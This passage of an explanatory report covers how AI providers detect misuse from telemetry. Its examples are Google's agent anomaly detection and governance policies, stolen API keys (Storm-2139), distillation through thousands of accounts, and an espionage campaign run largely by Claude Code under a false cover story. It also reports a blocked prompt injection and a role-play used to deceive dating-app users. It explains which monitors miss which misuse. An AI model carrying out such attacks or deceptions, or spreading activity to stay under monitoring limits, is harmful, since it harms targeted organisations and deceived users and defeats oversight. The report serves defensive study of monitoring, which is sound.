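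This is a large improvement, and the comparison was reasonably hard because the legitimate sessions also used many tokens. If every finding had to pass through both layers, each layer must have caught at least 76% of the misuse. The new detector raised "no additional false alarms", but the other detectors may already have raised some. The result is also weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate if the test was small, and Pogorelec doesn't give the number of sessions. When an event never happens in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 50 legitimate sessions, the new detector's false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

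The result also gives little evidence about the other categories. Waste shows up in token counts, which the first layer can measure with little computation. A single misuse of someone else's permissions might involve one ordinary tool call, which the first layer could easily miss.

### Rules that customers write

Google also plans to let customers decide what counts as an anomaly. In September 2026, Pogorelec quoted a statement on Google's blog by its engineer Achuth Narayan Rajagopal, who said customers would be able to describe anomalies in ordinary language, combine these descriptions with fixed rules and check their accuracy on past traffic.

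The customer would then define normal behaviour, instead of the software learning it. The inventory company could write, "Nobody outside the stock-taking team may list more than 1,000 items in a day." An annual stock-take would raise no alarm despite being rare, while a theft would raise one even if thefts had been common when monitoring began. The rule also specifies who has permission, which the language model could not learn from the trace.

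How much written rules add will depend partly on which sessions they check. If they check only sessions that the first layer has already picked out, the 60% limit in the earlier example still holds. A fixed rule, such as a limit on items per user, takes so little computation that it can run on every session. A rule in ordinary language, such as "flag any reply that gives the wrong deadline for faulty goods", needs a language model to read every reply it covers.

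Google already offers written rules in another product, which checks an agent's actions before they happen. These semantic governance policies entered public preview in June 2026. A language model compares each proposed tool call with the company's rules and the user's request, and blocks the call if it fails either check (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). In Google's example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased results only to company addresses, so the policy blocks an email to an outside investor. When a document contains hidden instructions to delete some drafts, the second check blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

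That second check would not stop the user from copying the catalogue, because the user asked for every page. Only a rule about bulk listing would stop it. Unlike Agent Anomaly Detection, the policy could act before the agent hands over the data, but the agent has to wait for a verdict on each call.

Google warns that the verdicts may vary and recommends a trial mode that records them without blocking anything. If the judge wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate calls, and its errors were independent, a stock-take with 120 legitimate calls would have a 70% chance of being interrupted at least once. The policies also don't cover streamed model responses.

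Google also advises customers to put any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings announcement, in the agent's instructions. If the date changes and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the old date. The kitchenware shop's outdated returns policy could mislead a judge just as it misled the assistant.

Testing rules on past traffic should reveal many mistakes before they affect anyone. Suppose the inventory company tests its rule on last quarter's logs, and the rule flags 36 stock-takes by temporary workers who were missing from the team list. The company corrects the list and tests the rule on 300,000 newer sessions, where it flags all four known thefts and nothing else.

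This is strong evidence that false alarms are rare, since the true rate is probably no higher than 3/300,000, or 0.001%. It is much weaker evidence about recall. A rule that caught only 47% of thefts would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The four thefts are also the ones that somebody had noticed, perhaps because they were large. If the logs contained an unnoticed theft, the test would count it as normal, and a rule that flagged it would appear to have raised a false alarm until someone investigated.

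## Stolen access, copied models and automated attacks: misuse seen in account activity

A company that runs its own agents can look up what each employee is allowed to do. A provider that sells access to a model, such as Microsoft or Anthropic, usually knows much less about its users. For each request it has an account, a time, a network address and a payment method, plus the text if it keeps a content log. Both companies have published reports of misuse on their services. Thieves ran models on stolen credentials, rival laboratories queried a model on a huge scale to copy its abilities, and a group of spies used an agent to break into other organisations. Many of the individual requests in these cases looked ordinary.

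### Stolen keys and Storm-2139

Programs usually prove their right to use a model by sending an API key, a long string of random characters, with each request. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves search that code for them.

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' keys to make prohibited content with the Azure OpenAI service, and then learned that the keys were stolen. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the thieves made thousands of harmful images. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images. Many of the images were sexual depictions of celebrities.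 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024, seized a website with a court's permission, and in February 2025 named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft does not say what led to the discovery in July. The complaint describes an abuse-monitoring system in which classifiers check for harmful prompts and images, another program assesses how often and how severely each customer's content breaks the rules, and staff can review what these programs flag. But Microsoft does not credit this system, or any change in traffic, with finding the thieves.

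The system links each prompt to the customer whose account it came through, and Microsoft emails that customer once it has confirmed abuse. If a thief is using the customer's key, the email goes to the victim, which can help because the victim knows that nobody at the company made the images.

Three of the defendants had used stolen access but, as far as Microsoft could tell, had made nothing that broke its content rules. Even a perfect content filter would have missed them, but ordinary telemetry might have caught them. If thieves copied the kitchenware shop's key and added 500 requests a day to its usual 2,000, the increase would be only 1.7 standard deviations, assuming the shop's daily total has a standard deviation of 300. A busy weekend could produce the same increase. But the shop's assistant writes only text, so the first request for an image would be new, and so would a request from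 a country where the shop has no servers. A program could check for both without reading any prompts, though it would also raise an alarm when the shop changed its hosting company.

Stolen keys can stay in use for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes criminals who used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a political hacker who used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign. Anthropic notes that a stolen key also helps hide the thief's identity, because the provider's records link the activity to the key's owner.

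Microsoft learned some things about Storm-2139 that it could not have learned from its logs. After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. One email described a proxy (a server that passes on other people's requests) with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft's records might show which keys such a proxy used, but not the names of the people behind it.

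### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Developers often distil their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals from distilling Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

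Anthropic cites somewhat different evidence in each case, mainly about who was responsible. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. Moonshot's request metadata (information that accompanies a request, other than its text) matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and compared the timing with the company's public product plans. Anthropic also says that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, but it does not say which signal it noticed first.

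eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports a June 2026 letter to two US senators about accounts linked to Alibaba. The accusation in the first row of this table comes from that letter, and the others come from Anthropic's September report. The last column divides exchanges by accounts, which for Zhipu assumes that all the exchanges went through the 273 accounts.

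| Laboratory and period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million a day | more than 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |

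It would be hard to catch most of these cases with an alarm on each account's request rate. The Claude Code sessions that Stella Laurenzo audited averaged 34 tool calls each, so one legitimate session could produce more traffic than the average account in three of these rows did in a day. A rate of 860 requests a day is also not extraordinary for software that works through a company's documents. The averages may, however, hide a few very busy accounts.

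Prompt wording may not have helped identify Moonshot's traffic either. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. Those customers had their own tasks, so their requests were probably as varied as ordinary traffic. Connections between accounts may be the best evidence in such a case.

Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time, because banning part of a network achieves little if the rest keeps working. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts.

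### A thousand accounts within normal limits

An operator can look for misuse in single requests, sessions, accounts or groups of linked accounts, and a campaign can look normal in all but the last. Suppose that a provider has 100,000 business accounts, which send an average of 300 requests a day with a standard deviation of 150. It investigates any account that sends more than 900. A rival then opens 1,000 accounts, and each sends 400 requests a day:

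| Unit | Measurement | Normal accounts | The rival's accounts | Standard deviations above normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | tokens in the answer | 600 ± 400 | 900 | 0.75 |
| Session | requests | 10 ± 8 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Account | requests a day | 300 ± 150 | 400 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 linked accounts | requests a day | 300,000 ± 4,700 | 400,000 | 21 |

No account comes near the limit, and the provider's total traffic rises by only 1.3%, which could be ordinary growth. The group stands out because the extra 100 requests per account accumulate in its total, while random differences between accounts largely cancel. If the accounts are independent, the standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of accounts, so here it is 150 × √1,000, or about 4,700 requests.

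The provider can do this sum only if it knows which accounts belong together. The 1,000 accounts might, for example, share 12 payment cards. That doesn't prove misuse, because a large company might pay for its employees' accounts in the same way and also use the model heavily. The provider would next check whether the accounts send similar prompts.

A program can measure similarity without anyone reading the prompts. One common method breaks each text into shingles, short overlapping runs of words. A 40-word prompt has 38 three-word shingles. If a second prompt changes one word in the middle, the two share 35 of their 41 distinct shingles, a similarity of 85%. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* says that, for what it calls its frontier models, Google may turn logged text into "anonymized shingles" to monitor abuse. The program still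 needs the text to make the shingles, so token counts and timings are not enough.

In an example from Anthropic, a user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt is little evidence of misuse, because many businesses might send something similar. Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In the invented case, the provider might find that 70% of the group's prompts nearly match one from another account in the group, compared with 2% at a large company whose employees do different jobs.

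Linking accounts also produces false alarms. A set of 101,000 accounts contains about 5.1 billion pairs. If one pair in a million shares a network address by chance, the provider gets about 5,100 false links. Requiring a second, equally rare and independent match would remove almost all of them. But real signals are seldom independent, since colleagues in one office tend to share a network, a payment card and working hours.

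Linking activity can also reveal misuse that a reader of one conversation would miss. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These characters talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio advertised the profiles as human and charged for messages. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges.

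### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The attackers misrepresented their purpose, and each task looked legitimate on its own.

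Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but doesn't specify whether this means the request rate, the number of days or repeated classifier warnings. It also doesn't say when the attacks began, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took. The investigation lasted another ten days, during which staff used Claude to help analyse the data and banned accounts as they identified them.

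The request rate was high but not unique to attackers. In a shorter account of the same campaign, Anthropic reported thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". A company testing its own website with several agents could easily send three requests a second, which adds up to 3,000 in less than 17 minutes. The rate first reported would have made the attackers much easier to detect.

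Anthropic also noticed that Claude was reading far more data than it wrote, and treats this as evidence that Claude was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person. Token counts alone would show this imbalance, but a legitimate review of long contracts would produce it too.

These examples suggest how each kind of record can help detect misuse. The signals in the second column are partly inferred from how the misuse worked, and the providers do not credit all of them for its detection.

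| Misuse | Possible signals without reading text | What the text can add | What may appear in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys | new region or network; odd hours; a kind of model the customer never uses; higher spending | prohibited images or requests | whether the owner gave permission |
| Distillation | shared payment or network; synchronised timing; high combined volume | repetitive prompts; a narrow focus on skills worth copying | whether the answers went into training |
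| Automated espionage | several requests a second; activity that continues for days; far more tokens in than out | names of targets; stolen passwords; the attackers' cover story | whether the target had agreed to a security test |

Investigators also ask customers, victims and other companies, for the reasons given in the last column. In some of Anthropic's distillation cases, industry partners confirmed that they had seen the same behaviour on their own services.

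It is unclear how often telemetry alone is enough to detect misuse. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It says it found them through both automated safeguards and investigations, but does not say how many came from each.

### A single harmful request

Account activity doesn't help detect a single harmful request from an ordinary customer. An accountant, for example, might have used a chatbot for two years from the same home, with the same card, sending about 20 messages a day. One evening she asks how to poison a colleague without getting caught, and she sends 21 messages that day. If her daily total has a standard deviation of six, that is 0.17 standard deviations above her average. She has no second account to link to this one, and her request takes no longer to process than a question about tax.

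The operator can catch this only by examining the request itself, usually with a classifier that checks every prompt. Such a classifier might also flag prompts from a novelist who writes about poisoners.

One request can start a wider inquiry. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about enhancing a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic investigated because of the subject and because the work was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave model access to dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

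The text of a conversation is less useful for identifying misuse when the same research can serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic describes two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. Its biology classifier mostly let their work through, by design, because it is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. Anthropic concludes that safe access in this area also requires information about users and their institutions.

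### Many users behind one account

Companies that resell access or build apps for many customers often send all requests through one account. Anthropic found an unauthorised reseller's account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on viruses related to smallpox. A monitor would learn little about any one customer from the account's average activity.

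The problem affects honest resellers too. Suppose an app has 5,000 users. One sends 50 requests a day, 40 of which break the provider's rules, and the others send ten each. Violations then make up 40 of the account's 50,040 daily requests, or 0.08%. A provider that acts when the share reaches 1% would do nothing, while one that cuts off the account after 40 violations would also cut off 4,999 innocent people.

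If each user has a separate identifier, the provider can see that 80% of one person's requests are violations and block only that person. On 11 November 2026, Google Cloud made these identifiers generally available for its Gemini models and its video generator, Veo. A reseller puts an anonymised user ID in each request's `safety_identifier` field, which helps Google avoid penalising the reseller's whole project.

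OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a similar identifier but does not require one. It advises developers to hash the user's name or email address, which turns it into a code, and to use a session ID for people who haven't logged in. OpenRouter warns that all requests without a user identifier share one identity per account, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone using that account.

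According to Google Cloud's *Custom metadata labels*, each label name can have up to 1,000 different values over the life of a billing account, after which Google may drop the label without notice. The page doesn't say whether this limit applies to safety identifiers. If so, the app with 5,000 users would exceed it.

A more basic weakness is that the reseller supplies the identifiers. An honest business has good reason to send accurate ones, since they protect its other customers, but an unauthorised reseller does not. The provider would still have to rely on network, payment and timing records to find unauthorised resellers.

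### Heavy users and the privacy cost of linking

Many legitimate users' activity resembles one of these campaigns. In a university class, 300 students might open accounts in the same week, use one campus network and paste in the same assignment. A shop that classifies a million product reviews sends the same instructions a million times. Researchers who test models are perhaps the closest match. Chauvin and colleagues sent an identical one-letter prompt to 189 endpoints every hour for months. Because real campaigns are rare, even an accurate detector of linked accounts could flag more legitimate groups than campaigns, as Axelsson's base-rate argument predicts.

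The harm from a false alarm depends partly on what the provider does next. A ban could stop the students' work just before a deadline, and banning every linked account would stop all 300 of them. Anthropic can instead require users to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. This is milder, but honest users have to hand over personal information, and some may lack suitable documents.

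Linking accounts also reduces privacy for people who are never suspected of misuse. To find accounts that share a card or network, a provider has to keep and compare these details for everyone. If an employee opens her private account on a work laptop, the provider might link it to her employer's account. The provider's staff could then end up examining her account if they investigated her employer's.

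Such records can reveal a lot even without the text. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. Identification was the purpose in that case, but the same technique would work on a journalist or a whistleblower. End-user identifiers carry a smaller risk of the same kind. Hashing an email address hides it from a casual reader but links everything that person sends. If the developer used a plain hash, anyone who already had the address could hash it and look for a match.

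Reading the text during an investigation can expose bystanders' confidential information. When Anthropic examined the traffic from Moonshot, it found internal code and working passwords from major Chinese companies. An engineer who thought they were using Kimi had typed these in, with no way of knowing that the requests went to Claude.

Providers restrict what they keep and who may read it, which limits what they can detect. For most Gemini models, Google Cloud may log prompts only after a classifier has flagged something suspicious, and it keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. For some newer models from other developers, including Claude Fable and GPT Astra, Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses and keeps them for up to 30 days, unless the developer has approved an exemption. Under the 30-day limit, if investigators discovered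 a campaign on its 45th day, the text from roughly the first 15 days would be gone, and they would have to reconstruct that period from whatever account records remained.
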